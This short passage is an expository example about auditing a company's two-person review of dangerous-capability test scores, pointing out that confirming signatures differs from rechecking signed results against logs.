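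An auditor of controls might confirm that a company requires two people to review every dangerous-capability test, and that both signed. To find out whether the second reviewer would have caught a wrong score, the auditor would have to recheck some of the signed results from the logs.
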